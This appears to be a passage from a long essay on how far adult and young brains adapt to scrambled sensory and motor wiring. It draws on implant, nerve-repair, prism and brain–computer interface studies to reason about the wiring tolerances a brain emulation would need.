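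Azadpour and Balaban's account better fits the lack of improvement in vowel recognition. Three hours of practice with a large shift improved vowel recognition, while six hours with a reversal produced no measurable improvement. The comparison is rough, because Green and colleagues trained only four people and used speech with much more frequency detail than a four-channel simulation. Still, it suggests that people can partly relearn a shifted map within hours but that they mostly work around a reversed one.

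There is much less evidence on fully scrambled frequencies. Baskent and Shannon (2003), in *Speech recognition under conditions of frequency-place compression and expansion*, tested a milder distortion that kept the frequencies in order. Listeners generally did best when each band of a simulated implant stayed at its natural place, and worse when the map was squeezed or stretched. The experiment measured the immediate effect, not how well people could learn to adapt.

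During surgery, the tip of an electrode array occasionally folds back on itself inside the cochlea, so the deepest electrodes end up beside shallower ones and their pitches come in the wrong order. Clinicians usually switch off some of the affected electrodes or operate again, so these patients provide little evidence on whether the brain could adapt to the wrong order.

### Brainstem implants

A cochlear implant can't help people who have no working hearing nerve, often because surgeons had to cut it to remove tumours caused by the genetic disease neurofibromatosis type 2. An auditory brainstem implant bypasses the nerve with a small pad of electrodes, typically 12 to 21, on the surface of the cochlear nucleus, the brain's first relay for hearing.

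The cochlear nucleus has a frequency map, but its layers run down into the tissue at an angle, so electrodes on the surface do not sample it neatly from low to high. Neighbouring electrodes can produce pitches that are in the wrong order or barely differ, and the pattern varies from person to person.

Clinicians deal with this by asking. They stimulate two electrodes in turn, the user says which sounds higher, and they repeat this until they can rank all the usable electrodes. The processor then sends low frequencies to the electrodes that sound low. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so 21 electrodes in a completely unknown order need at least

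$$\log_2(21!)\approx 65.5,$$

or 66 comparisons.

Emulation builders could use the same procedure. Sorting 100 groups of hearing fibres would take at least 525 comparisons, or about 45 minutes at five seconds each. Sorting 30,000 fibres one by one would take at least 400,000 comparisons and 560 hours, and a person might hear nothing from a single fibre. Ranking is therefore practical only if the builders already know roughly which fibres belong together.

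Some electrodes on the pad also excite the wrong pathway and cause tingling, dizziness or muscle twitches. This is a small example of connecting a signal to the wrong sense. Clinicians turn these electrodes down or off, because patients do not come to hear a tingle as sound, even when it varies with speech.

Most users whose nerves were damaged by tumours become aware of sound and get help with lip-reading, but understand little speech by sound alone. Results from users without tumours count against the missing pitch order as the explanation. In *Open Set Speech Perception with Auditory Brainstem Implant?* (2005), Colletti and Shannon compared the two groups. The tumour patients averaged 10% on a speech test. Those who had lost their hearing nerves in other ways averaged 59%, and some scored close to 100%, although their electrodes sat in the same place.

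Surgeons have also tried needle-like electrodes that reach the deeper layers of the nucleus. These gave users a wider range of pitches but did not improve their speech recognition, perhaps because fewer than a quarter of the needles made users hear anything. Damage to particular cells may therefore matter more than pitch order. Some people with brainstem implants can understand speech through a poor frequency map, usually after a clinician has put it in order, but this doesn't show that the brain can reorder the map itself.

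### Age, earlier hearing and training

Children born deaf adapt to implants best if they receive them early. Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002), in *A Sensitive Period for the Development of the Central Auditory System in Children with Cochlear Implants*, measured how quickly the cortex responded to sound in 104 such children. Those implanted by age three and a half usually had normal response times within about six months, while those implanted after seven usually still lacked them after years of use.

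A young child's brain can build its hearing around whatever the implant delivers, because it has no older frequency map that conflicts with the signal. Gifford, Noble and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between Spectral Modulation Detection and Speech Recognition*, compared 542 adults with 36 children who had become deaf before learning to speak. Adults who could hear finer differences in the pattern of frequencies understood speech better. The children showed no significant link, so they may be using the signal differently, although the sample was small.

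There is less evidence on whether children cope better with misplaced frequencies in particular. *Pediatric cochlear implantation* reports only a weak relationship between mismatch and the quietest tones children could hear after three years. This is a poor test of coping, because a child can detect a tone even when it sounds at the wrong pitch.

An emulation of an adult would have an adult's settled frequency map, so the relevant comparison is with people who grew up hearing and became deaf later. They already know the language and can use context to work out what an unfamiliar sound must have been. Adults who have been deaf since early childhood can't remember what speech should sound like, and they usually gain much less from a first implant.

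Even so, adult brains keep some low-level plasticity. Midbrain neurons in cats can fire in time with electric pulses only up to a certain rate, which is lower in cats that grew up deaf. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century*, a review, describes an experiment in which long-term stimulation in adulthood restored this limit in cats deaf since birth. The stimulation changed how quickly neurons could follow a signal, which seems easier than changing where the signal goes.

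Most adults adapt mainly in the first months. *Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration* (2026) found the largest changes in speech understanding and brain responses during that period, and little further change after about six months. Fu and colleagues note that smaller improvements can continue for years.

How much listeners adapt depends partly on how they practise. In the five-day experiment with shifted speech, repeated testing alone brought no improvement, and training on whole sentences did little for vowels. Listeners improved most when they practised telling similar vowels apart. Introducing the shift gradually also helps. When researchers gave one group a shift that grew in steps and another the full shift at once, both learned over fifteen one-hour sessions, but the first group learned faster.

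Chemical signals in the brain may explain some of the differences between users. Glennon, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Locus coeruleus activity improves cochlear implant performance*, studied the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem region that releases noradrenaline widely through the brain and promotes plasticity. They trained rats to respond to one sound for food and ignore others, deafened them, gave them cochlear implants and trained them again. Activity in the locus coeruleus predicted when each rat would start responding to the implant and how accurate it would become.

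Rats that received stimulation in the region could do the task within three days, while others needed up to 16, according to Hearing Health Matters. One of the researchers, Mario Svirsky, cautioned in Medical Xpress (2022) that the task used simple sounds, whereas people have to follow speech in noisy places. A rat can also succeed by learning that one new sensation means food, without restoring its frequency map. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that stimulation can speed up plasticity than that it can help plasticity repair more kinds of error.

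### Which errors people overcome

| Error | Main evidence | How much people recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 2 to 4 mm | Dorman and Ketten; Sagi and colleagues | From about a third to nearly all of the loss in speech understanding, within a week to three months |
| Shift of 6 to 7 mm | Rosen and colleagues; Dorman and Ketten | Almost half of the loss in hours; vowels remain difficult |
| Different shifts in the two ears | Bernstein and colleagues | No sign of repair in the circuits that compare timing |
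| Reversed order | Blesser; Green and colleagues; Azadpour and Balaban | Some sentences and conversation; no clear gain in identifying vowels |
| Scrambled order | Folded electrode arrays, brainstem implants | Unknown, because clinicians correct the order or switch electrodes off |
| Signals on the wrong sense | Brainstem implants | No sign of repair; clinicians turn the electrodes down or off |

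How hard it is to adapt to an error seems to depend more on how far the signals move than on how much information it takes to describe the error. People cope much better with a shift than with a reversal, even though a shift takes about ten bits to correct and a reversal takes one. A 3-millimetre shift moves each signal by 9% of the cochlea's length, while a reversal moves the average signal by half of it.

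A random scramble would move the average signal by a third of the cochlea's length, which is less than a reversal does, but it would also separate neighbouring frequencies that a reversal keeps together. Listeners had difficulty even with speech whose frequencies were reversed, so there is little reason to expect that they could adapt to a scrambled nerve. However, nobody in these experiments practised for more than a matter of hours. Months of daily use might help more, as they did for the men with shifted maps.

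If the builders of an emulation kept the hearing nerve's fibres in order and placed the whole frequency map within 3 millimetres, or about 2,600 fibres, of its true position, an emulated adult with normal plasticity could probably learn to understand speech. The builders would have to align the two ears with each other more carefully, because the person may never adapt to a mismatch between them.

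## Rotated eyes, rerouted senses and misgrown nerves

Cochlear implants change the signals entering the hearing nerve but leave the nerve where it is. In other cases, surgery or an accident has left animals or people with nerve fibres that lead to the wrong part of the brain or the wrong muscle. These cases are closer to the mistakes an emulation's builders might make. Some of the animals never adapted, while some of the people recovered almost completely.

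### Frogs that strike the wrong way

In the early 1940s the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the muscles around newts' eyes and rotated the eyeballs by 180 degrees, leaving the optic nerves intact. When he held food above a newt, it lunged downwards, and when he held food in front of it, it turned to look behind. The newts were still making the same mistakes months later.

In frogs, Sperry also cut the optic nerve, which regrows in amphibians. Sight returned within weeks, but frogs with rotated eyes struck at flies in exactly the wrong direction. The fibres had evidently grown back to their old targets in the brain, although this ruined the frog's aim. Sperry proposed that chemical labels guide each fibre to its target, and later researchers identified some of these labels. *Optic nerve regeneration in larval zebrafish exhibits spontaneous capacity* reports that regrown fibres in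 young zebrafish also recover their map order, though they do not reliably grow to the correct side of the brain.

An upside-down picture is a simple error that combines a left–right flip with an up–down flip. Two bits are enough to specify the correction, and neighbouring points remain neighbours. But on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 fibres, it moves the average signal 765 places, further than a random permutation would. Like reversed frequencies in hearing, this error can be very hard to overcome even though it is easy to describe.

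A frog's aim depends on largely inborn circuits, so its failure might not carry over to mammals, but Sperry's rats did little better. After he crossed the nerves from their hind feet, a rat shocked on one foot pulled up the other. Monkeys with crossed arm nerves did relearn some movements.

At least one amphibian circuit can adjust to a rotated eye. Each side of a clawed frog's midbrain has a direct map from the opposite eye and a relayed map from the eye on the same side. When researchers rotated one eye of a tadpole, the direct map stayed as it was, but the relay fibres grew new connections until the two maps matched. Frogs raised in the dark did not make this correction, and the ability mostly disappeared a few months after the tadpole became a frog. The repair brought the two eyes into agreement but did not turn the picture the right way up.

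### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgeons can redirect nerve fibres before connections in the cortex have settled. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers destroy part of the midbrain where many optic fibres normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Optic fibres then grow into that part of the thalamus, which passes their signals on to the auditory cortex.

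Mriganka Sur and colleagues did this to newborn ferrets. When the animals grew up, neurons in their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, and neurons that preferred similar angles were grouped in patches, as they are in the visual cortex. Makin and Krakauer note that the sideways connections within the auditory cortex also came to resemble those of the visual cortex, although the surgery had not touched the cortex itself.

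Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. They had rewired only one side of each brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a light and to another after a sound, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they showed lights to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the light spout. The ferrets could still do this after the researchers destroyed the usual visual relay on that side, but mostly failed once the auditory cortex was destroyed too. The ferrets were therefore using the auditory cortex to see, and they treated its signals as light rather than sound.

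The resulting vision was crude, and the ferrets could make out stripes only if they were wider than those a normal visual pathway can resolve. Makin and Krakauer argue that detecting a light is a generic task that any sensory cortex might manage, and that nobody showed the ferrets using their new map of line angles. That is fair for the spout test, but seeing stripes takes a little more than detecting light. Frost, Boire and colleagues (2000), in *Surgically created neural pathways mediate visual pattern discrimination*, also found that hamsters with similar rewiring could tell visual patterns apart about as well as normal hamsters.

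These animals are the best evidence that a brain can use signals from one sense that arrive through the pathway of another. However, they had surgery so early that, in hamsters at least, fibres from the thalamus had not yet reached the cortex. The optic fibres were also still growing and kept much of their order as they entered the new relay. An emulated adult would have a finished auditory cortex, and its fibres would stay wherever the builders attached them. Adults whose brainstem implants cause tingling instead of sound are a closer comparison, and they do not learn to hear the tingling as sound.

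### Goggles and prisms

Adult humans adapt to an upside-down picture much better than frogs do. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore an inverting lens over one eye and kept the other covered. After eight days he could move around and reach for things fairly well, and the scene sometimes seemed upright to him. From the 1930s, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler in Innsbruck had volunteers spend weeks wearing goggles that inverted or reversed the picture. Some learned to ride a bicycle, and some said the world looked upright again.

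Linden, Kallenbach and colleagues (1999), in *The myth of upright vision*, tested that last claim on four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. All four quickly learned to move and reach correctly, but none reported upright vision. The researchers also used a test that does not rely on people's descriptions of their experience. A disc that is brighter at the top normally looks like a bump, because we assume that light comes from above. Through the goggles it looked like a dent, and this did not change with practice. Brain scans showed no change in the map in the early visual cortex.

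Ten days may have been too short. In 1996 Yoichi Sugita reported that after monkeys had worn left–right reversing prisms for months, some neurons in their visual cortex began to respond to the opposite side of the scene as well as their usual side. This suggests that the adult map can change to some extent, but these neurons did not simply swap one side for the other.

Wedge prisms cause a milder error by shifting the whole picture sideways. Someone who throws balls at a target while wearing them misses at first, hits it after a few dozen throws, and then misses on the other side when the prisms come off. Martin, Keating and colleagues (1996), in *Throwing while looking through prisms*, found that practice with one arm did not help the other, and practice at overarm throws often did not help with underarm ones. This suggests that the throwers had adjusted particular movements, because learning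 to see the target in its true place should have improved every kind of throw.

Charles Harris proposed in 1965 that people who adapt to prisms often change where they feel their arm to be, rather than where they see the target. Richard Held and Alan Hein found that volunteers adapted when they moved their own hand in view, but not when an apparatus moved it for them. An emulation would probably need a body it could control, since playing it a film of the world might teach it little about how its arm movements relate to what it sees.

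Barn owls can go further and rebuild the midbrain map that combines where sounds come from with where things appear. Eric Knudsen fitted young owls with prisms that shifted their view by 23 degrees. Over several weeks the sound map moved to match, and nerve fibres grew new connections in the circuit that feeds it. Adult owls changed very little when they got the full shift at once, but adapted much better when Knudsen's group increased it in steps of about 6 degrees. People also learn shifted speech faster when the shift grows gradually.

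### Two ways to correct an error

Goggles and owls illustrate two different remedies for the same kind of fault. Let $s$ be the signals from the sensors, $P$ the wrong arrangement in which they reach the brain, $M$ the brain's map, and $D$ the circuits that use this map to choose an action $a$. Then

$$a = D\,M\,P\,s.$$

A brain could rebuild its map, replacing $M$ with $MP^{-1}$, which corrects the error at once for every circuit that uses the map. Or it could keep the map and change $D$, so that the same map activity leads to a different action. Each circuit then has to learn separately, which is why someone can learn to throw overarm through prisms and still miss underarm. Young owls changed the map, while people wearing goggles seem mostly to have changed how they used it.

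Changing $D$ works only if the map's own circuits still produce something useful. The early visual cortex finds edges by comparing neighbouring points. An upside-down picture has as many edges as an upright one, so later circuits can learn what the inverted edges mean. In a scrambled picture, neighbouring points are unrelated, so comparing them might lose much of the information before it reached any circuit that could learn to unscramble it. People's ability to adapt to inverting goggles is therefore weak evidence that anyone could adapt to a random permutation.

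### Critical periods and late sight

In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye shut in kittens. After a few days of closure in the second month of life, most neurons in the visual cortex no longer responded to that eye, even once it was reopened. Months of closure in adult cats had no such effect. During this early critical period, connections from the two eyes compete for space in the cortex, and an eye that sends no useful signals loses space to the other. The flexibility that helps a young brain adapt to wrong signals can therefore also cause lasting damage.

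People who are born blind and gain sight later have the reverse of a mis-wired emulation's problem. Their eyes send roughly the right signals to the right places, but their visual cortex has developed without those signals. Project Prakash, a programme in India led by the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha, provides surgery for children with cataracts and studies how they learn to see. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested five of these children, aged 8 to 17, soon after their operations. The children felt an object and then had to pick it out by sight from two choices. They were right only 58% of the time, close to guessing, but 92% of the time when they had first seen the object instead of feeling it. Three took the test again between a few days and several months later and did much better.

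So these children could quickly learn to link what they saw with what they felt. But most people who gain sight this late never reach normal acuity, partly because early blindness often leaves the eyes making constant involuntary movements. Complex vision also suffers. *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex* (Fine, Wade and colleagues, 2003) describes a man who lost his sight at three and regained it in one eye about 40 years later. He was good at seeing motion but had great trouble recognising faces and three-dimensional objects.

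An emulation of a sighted adult would start with a fully developed visual cortex and decades of visual memories, so it could do much better than these patients if its fibres were connected correctly. If they were connected wrongly, it would have to change early circuits that seem hard to change after childhood.

### Cut nerves in the hand

A surgeon can stitch together the ends of a cut nerve in the forearm, and the fibres then grow back towards the hand at no more than 1 or 2 millimetres a day. *Hand function after nerve repair* (Lundborg and Rosén, 2007) explains that the surgeon can line up bundles of fibres but not single ones, so some fibres always grow to the wrong place. A crushed nerve heals better because it keeps the tubes that guide each fibre, and the hand's map in the cortex then returns to normal. A cut also kills some of the sensory neurons, possibly 20% to 50% of them. A repaired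 nerve therefore has missing fibres as well as misplaced ones, which makes it a harsher test of plasticity than wiring errors alone.

Recovery depends strongly on age. Lundborg and Rosén (2001), in *Sensory relearning after nerve repair*, tested how well 54 patients aged 4 to 72 could recognise things by touch. Those injured before the age of about 5 to 10 did best. Results then fell rapidly with age and levelled out after puberty, much as they do for learning a second language.

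*Functional outcome thirty years after median and ulnar nerve repair* followed 45 people for a median of 31 years. Those injured before age 12 had regained 87% of full function, while those injured between 12 and 20 had regained 67%. The younger group was also better at telling where on the hand they had been touched. In *Poor electroneurography but excellent hand function 31 years after nerve repair* (2013), Chemnitz, Andersson and colleagues tested the nerves of 44 such patients and found that the signals were equally abnormal whatever the age at injury. They concluded that children recover better because their brains are more plastic.

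This is probably right, but the nerve tests don't prove it, because they measure the strength and speed of a nerve's signals, not where each fibre ends. Fibres have less distance to grow in a child's arm, so they might reach the right patch of skin more often. Brain scans from the same Swedish research programme fit either explanation. Touch produced normal-looking activity in people injured before the age of nine and unusually widespread activity in those injured as teenagers.

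Around 1900, several researchers had their own nerves cut and stitched to find out how touch returns. In *Touch localization after nerve repair in the hand*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2023) instead tested 18 adult patients. They touched 18 marked points on the patients' hands, without letting the patients see the marks. After each touch, the patient clicked on a photograph of the hand to show where they had felt it. Their errors were larger than normal only in the area served by the repaired nerve. Seven patients were about as accurate with the injured hand as with the other, including all three whose nerve had been only partly cut. A few patients often felt a touch on the wrong finger.

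Most of these adults had been living with the repaired nerve for years, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the remaining errors. But the errors are smaller than might be expected, either because most fibres end up near their old positions or because the patients have learned to correct for many that don't. Nobody can tell which, because there is no way to trace every fibre in a living hand.

Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, scanned the brains of 21 patients and 30 uninjured people while a device vibrated against each fingertip. The patients' fingers produced activity patterns as distinct from each other as normal, but the relationships between the patterns had changed, especially around the middle finger. One patient often felt touches to the index finger on the middle finger, and the patterns for these two fingers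 were unusually similar. Across the group, though, the study found no reliable link between an altered map and poor touch. The map for the uninjured hand was also slightly unusual, possibly because the patients had changed how they used both hands.

Weber and colleagues suspect that the cortex stayed largely the same and that the map looks different because the fibres now come from different patches of skin. Earlier experiments on monkeys support this. When surgeons joined the brain-side end of one hand nerve to the skin-side end of another, touching the newly connected skin activated the first nerve's area of cortex. The cortex still processed signals according to where the fibres entered, as a mis-wired emulation's cortex would.

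Training seems to help adults. In a trial by Rosén and Lundborg, 14 patients started sensory training soon after surgery, using a glove that turned touch into sound, while 12 began ordinary training three months later. After a year, the first group was better at recognising things by touch. The trial was small, and the groups differed in both timing and method, so we can't tell which mattered. Lundborg and Rosén also report that adults with better verbal learning and spatial reasoning tend to regain more of their sense of touch. This suggests that part of recovery is learning what the altered signals mean, rather than restoring the old ones.

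### Faces that move by themselves

Misgrown fibres also cause trouble when they carry commands to muscles. After damage to the facial nerve, some people's eye closes on one side whenever they smile, or the corner of their mouth pulls up when they blink. These linked movements are called synkinesis. According to *Electromyography as an Objective Outcome Measure for the Therapeutic Effect of Biofeedback*, about 20% to 30% of patients with Bell's palsy, a sudden facial paralysis, heal incompletely, usually with synkinesis as the result.

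*Pathogenesis, diagnosis and therapy of facial synkinesis* (Guntinas-Lichius, Prengel and colleagues, 2022) explains that a damaged fibre often grows back with several branches. If one branch reaches a muscle around the mouth and another reaches the eyelid, a single command moves both. When the two muscles pull against each other, the face may not move and can look paralysed. In rare cases, fibres meant for another gland reach the tear gland instead, and the patient weeps while eating.

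The linked movements take 12 to 15 months to settle into their final pattern. After that, they do not simply fade with practice, even though patients use their faces all day and can see their mistakes in a mirror. Treatment starts with training in which patients watch their own muscle activity, followed by botulinum toxin to weaken the unwanted movement. The evidence for these treatments is fairly weak because it comes mostly from existing patient records.

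Plasticity cannot fully solve this problem because the branching happens outside the brain. If a fibre reaches two muscles, every spike it carries goes to both. A patient can only learn to rely more on fibres that reach just one of them. This error is easy to avoid in an emulation, because software fibres branch only if the builders program them to. But if the builders saved effort by driving several muscles from one fibre, they would create the same fault, and the emulated person could not correct it by learning.

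The motor cortex also changes in these patients. *Beyond motor recovery*, a 2026 review, reports that larger changes go with more severe synkinesis, and recommends mental practice to reverse the changes. But the synkinesis could just as well cause the changes, since muscles that always move together also send their feedback together.

### Borrowed nerves

Surgeons sometimes misconnect a nerve on purpose. If an accident tears the nerves to the arm out of the spinal cord, they can take a working nerve with a less important job and attach it to the paralysed muscle. Andy McKenzie cites these nerve transfers as evidence that an emulation could adapt.

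*Comparison between partial ulnar and intercostal nerve transfers for reconstructing elbow flexion* (Kakinoki, Ikeguchi and colleagues, 2010) reports on 16 adults who could not bend an elbow. In eight of them, surgeons rerouted about a tenth of the ulnar nerve, which moves the wrist and fingers. In the other eight, they rerouted two intercostal nerves, which help with breathing. The ulnar group could lift the forearm against gravity after an average of 37 weeks and the intercostal group after 63 weeks, mostly because the ulnar fibres had a shorter distance to grow.

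At first, patients move the elbow by attempting the nerve's old movement. Separating the two movements takes much longer:

| Nerve used | Its old job | Link at first | When control separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the ulnar nerve | Moving the wrist and fingers | Bending the elbow is hard with the wrist and fingers straight | 65 weeks after surgery, on average (Kakinoki and colleagues) |
| Intercostal nerves | Breathing | The elbow bends with a breath | Gradually over 1 to 2 years, never completely |
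| C7 nerve root from the other side | Moving the healthy arm | The injured arm moves only with the healthy one | After about 5 years in most patients |

The intercostal nerve figures come from Shen's 2022 review, *Plasticity of the Central Nervous System Involving Peripheral Nerve Transfer*, and the C7 root figures come from *Contralateral C7 nerve transfer*, which describes 25 years of such operations. Transferring a nerve from the diaphragm gives similar results. *Elbow Flexion Recovery and Respiratory Function in Total Traumatic Brachial Plexus Injury* found that involuntary biceps activity during breathing peaked in the first years after surgery and then came under control.

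The patients with ulnar transfers took 28 weeks to progress from lifting the forearm to lifting it with straight fingers, while those with intercostal transfers took 10. Kakinoki and colleagues suggest that bending an elbow is easier to separate from breathing than from hand movements. Shen argues that ulnar transfers succeed more often partly because the hand and elbow already work together and share some pathways from the brain. These views are compatible, since a shared pathway could make a movement easier to start and harder to isolate.

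Some evidence suggests that the brain's motor map changes too. After an intercostal transfer, the spot on the cortex where stimulation most easily moves the biceps shifts over a year or two from the chest area towards the arm area. Shen attributes this to existing connections between the two areas, through which the arm area gains control of the chest's nerve cells. But the evidence is mixed. *Mapping Motor Neuroplasticity after Successful Surgical Brachial Plexus Reconstruction* describes one study of four patients in which the map moved and another of nine in which it did not. *Cortical Plasticity After Surgical Tendon Transfer in Tetraplegics* reports a shift within months after surgeons moved an elbow muscle's tendon to the hand, but stresses that very few patients took part.

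Nerve transfers suggest that an emulation whose elbow and wrist commands were swapped as whole bundles could probably learn to move again, perhaps after a year or more of practice. Every fibre in the transferred bundle goes to the same muscle, so the patient only has to learn that this nerve now bends the elbow. It does not matter which fibre reaches which part of the biceps. If every muscle instead received a random mixture of fibres from all over the body, the person would have no old movement to attempt as a starting point.

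### The dispute over reorganisation

For decades, neuroscientists explained many such recoveries by reorganisation, in which a part of the cortex takes on a new job. This idea owes much to experiments on monkeys. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* recounts how Michael Merzenich and colleagues removed a finger from monkeys and found that the areas for the neighbouring fingers had spread into its territory by up to about 2 millimetres. Pons and colleagues later studied monkeys that had lost all feeling in one arm years earlier, and found that the entire arm area, 10 to 14 millimetres wide, responded to touches on the face. Scans of human amputees seemed to show similar reorganisation, and some researchers thought it caused phantom pain, which is felt in the missing limb. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor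 cortex following arm amputation*, found that phantom pain did not depend on how much the map had changed.

Makin and Krakauer reject the idea that brain areas reorganise in this way. They would accept that an area had reorganised only if it received a new input, performed a computation it could not perform before, and used this to guide behaviour. In their view, no known case meets all three conditions, and the supposed takeovers are existing connections that have grown stronger. They also criticise the usual mapping method, in which experimenters touched different parts of the body and labelled each spot on the cortex with the part that produced the strongest response. After an amputation, experimenters cannot touch the missing hand, so even a weak response to the face can be the strongest they record.

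One example comes from mice, whose cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. After a small stroke destroyed one patch, researchers plucked out all the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on the one whose patch was gone. Neurons in neighbouring patches that already responded to that whisker then responded more strongly, but no other neurons there began responding to it.

The monkeys with numb arms are harder to explain this way, because new nerve fibres seem to have grown. But according to Shen's review, most of this growth was in the brainstem and thalamus rather than the cortex. When researchers silenced the brainstem relay for the hand, the responses to the chin disappeared from the cortex's hand area. For an emulation, the location of the growth matters little as long as the growth helps. Here it probably didn't help, since signals from the chin do nothing to restore feeling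 in a hand.

In the most direct test, *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and again at intervals afterwards, for between six months and five years. Participants moved each finger in the scanner before the operation and tried to move each missing finger after it. The brain activity patterns hardly changed. A program trained on the scans from before the operation identified which missing finger someone was trying to move about 90% of the time for two participants and 67% for the third, whose hand was already impaired before surgery. The brain area for the lips did not spread into the hand area.

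Three people are a small sample, but this design avoids the main weakness of earlier studies, which compared amputees with other people rather than with their own maps from before the amputation. A more serious limitation is that the participants were trying to move. The effort sends signals from other parts of the brain into the touch area, so the hand map might look intact even if some of its neurons had also begun to respond to touch elsewhere on the body. Some researchers therefore think preservation and reorganisation can coexist. Schone and colleagues acknowledge this view and note that remapping does seem to occur in children who lose a limb.

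Defenders of reorganisation can also point to blindness. Cohen, Celnik and colleagues (1997), in *Functional relevance of cross-modal plasticity in blind humans*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of people blind from an early age, which caused them to make mistakes in reading Braille. Their visual cortex was evidently helping to process touch. In a later study, Cohen's group found no such effect in people who had lost their sight after the age of 14. Makin and Krakauer can reply that much of the cortex handles several senses even in sighted people, so blindness strengthens a role the area already had. The dispute is then partly about what counts as a new function, but both sides can agree that the largest changes happen in childhood.

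An adult cortex can keep its map of a hand for years after the hand is lost. An emulation of that cortex is therefore unlikely to re-sort a scrambled nerve by itself, but it should tolerate a long wait for the right connections. Shen cites a case in which hand and arm areas returned to their original places within six months of a hand transplant, after four years without a hand.

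## Brain–computer interfaces with deliberately scrambled mappings

In a brain–computer interface, the experimenters write the decoder that turns recorded brain activity into cursor movements, so they can scramble the mapping exactly as they like and see whether the brain recovers. When a cut nerve regrows in someone's hand, by contrast, nobody can tell which fibre went where. Interfaces also let researchers study learning without accounting for the mechanics of a limb or the circuits of the spinal cord (Sakellaridi, 2019). These experiments are therefore the closest thing yet to an emulation whose motor fibres go to the wrong muscles.

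### A decoder with three neurons

The simplest decoder is linear:

$$v = Wn.$$

Here $n$ lists the neurons' firing rates, measured relative to their averages, and $v$ is the velocity of the cursor. Each column of $W$ gives the direction in which one neuron pushes the cursor. Take three neurons and

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neuron 1 pushes the cursor right, neuron 2 pushes it up, and neuron 3 has no effect. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 get the same input, so they always fire together. The activity then always has the form $(a, b, a)$, and the effect of an error depends on which two columns the experimenter swaps:

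| Columns swapped | Velocity (right, up) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(a, b)$ | Full control |
| 1 and 3 | $(a, b)$ | None |
| 1 and 2 | $(b, a)$ | Full control, once the user learns to aim up in order to go right |
| 2 and 3 | $(a, a)$ | The cursor moves only along a diagonal |

In a graph with one axis for each firing rate, every pattern these neurons produce lies on the plane where the first and third rates are equal. This plane represents their existing patterns of joint activity. If the experimenter swaps columns 1 and 2, the user can regain control by choosing different points on the plane. But if columns 2 and 3 are swapped, no point on the plane will move the cursor straight up, so neurons 1 and 3 have to learn to fire at different rates.

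### A monkey learns a shuffled decoder

Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, recorded from the motor cortex of two macaques while the animals moved an arm. They fitted a linear decoder that predicted shoulder and elbow angles, then restrained the arm and used the decoder to move a cursor. Each monkey had to hold the cursor briefly at the centre of the screen and then move it to one of eight targets within ten seconds. The decoder used only 15 neurons in one monkey and 10 in the other, and it stayed the same from day to day.

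The first monkey practised for about two hours a day. Its performance levelled off after day 8 and remained steady until the experiment ended on day 19. By then it could control the cursor well from the first minutes of each session. Over the last part of the experiment, 14 of the 15 neurons kept the same preferred direction (the direction of movement for which they fired most). The monkeys seemed to depend on the whole set of neurons, since accuracy fell by more than half when the researchers disconnected three at random.

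Preferred directions are hard to interpret in these experiments, partly because the equation that converts firing into cursor movement builds in a correlation. A neuron whose weight pushes the cursor right will tend to fire more when the cursor moves right. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, discusses how researchers should measure preferred directions and what constrains them.

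Ganguly and Carmena then randomly reassigned the decoder's weights among a new set of 41 neurons in one monkey. The shuffled decoder could no longer predict the arm's movements. Yet from the third day to the eighth, the monkey completed 94% of trials correctly and took an average of 2.5 seconds to reach a target, about as long as with an ordinary decoder.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a brain could overcome a random permutation, though it comes from only one monkey. The monkey needed just one good firing pattern for each of eight targets, and many patterns would work for each target because the decoder reduced 41 firing rates to two joint angles. It didn't have to find the right permutation among the $41!$ ways to reassign the weights, which would take about 165 bits to specify. Someone with a shuffled nerve to the hand would have far fewer alternative solutions, because they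 would have to control dozens of muscles at once.

### Why some changes are harder to learn

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tested whether existing patterns of joint neural activity limit what a monkey can learn within a few hours. They recorded 85 to 91 signals from the motor cortex of each of two monkeys. Each signal came from one electrode and could combine several neurons. The activity at any moment is a point in a space of about 90 dimensions, but these points stayed close to a flat surface with far fewer. This surface had an estimated 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the day, and just under 10 on average. They call it the intrinsic manifold and presume that it reflects how the neurons are connected.

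Their decoder had two steps. The first reduced the signals $u$ to ten patterns of joint activity, and the second turned these patterns into a velocity. Leaving out a term that smooths the movement,

$$v = B\,L\,u,$$

where $L$ extracts the ten patterns and $B$ turns them into movement. The researchers could scramble the decoder at either step:

$$v = B\,P_{\text{patterns}}\,L\,u \qquad\text{or}\qquad v = B\,L\,P_{\text{signals}}\,u.$$

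Shuffling the patterns is like swapping columns 1 and 2 in the three-neuron example, because the old patterns still give full control. Shuffling the signals is like swapping columns 2 and 3, because good control requires signals to vary together in new ways. Attaching motor fibres to the wrong muscles would also shuffle the signals.

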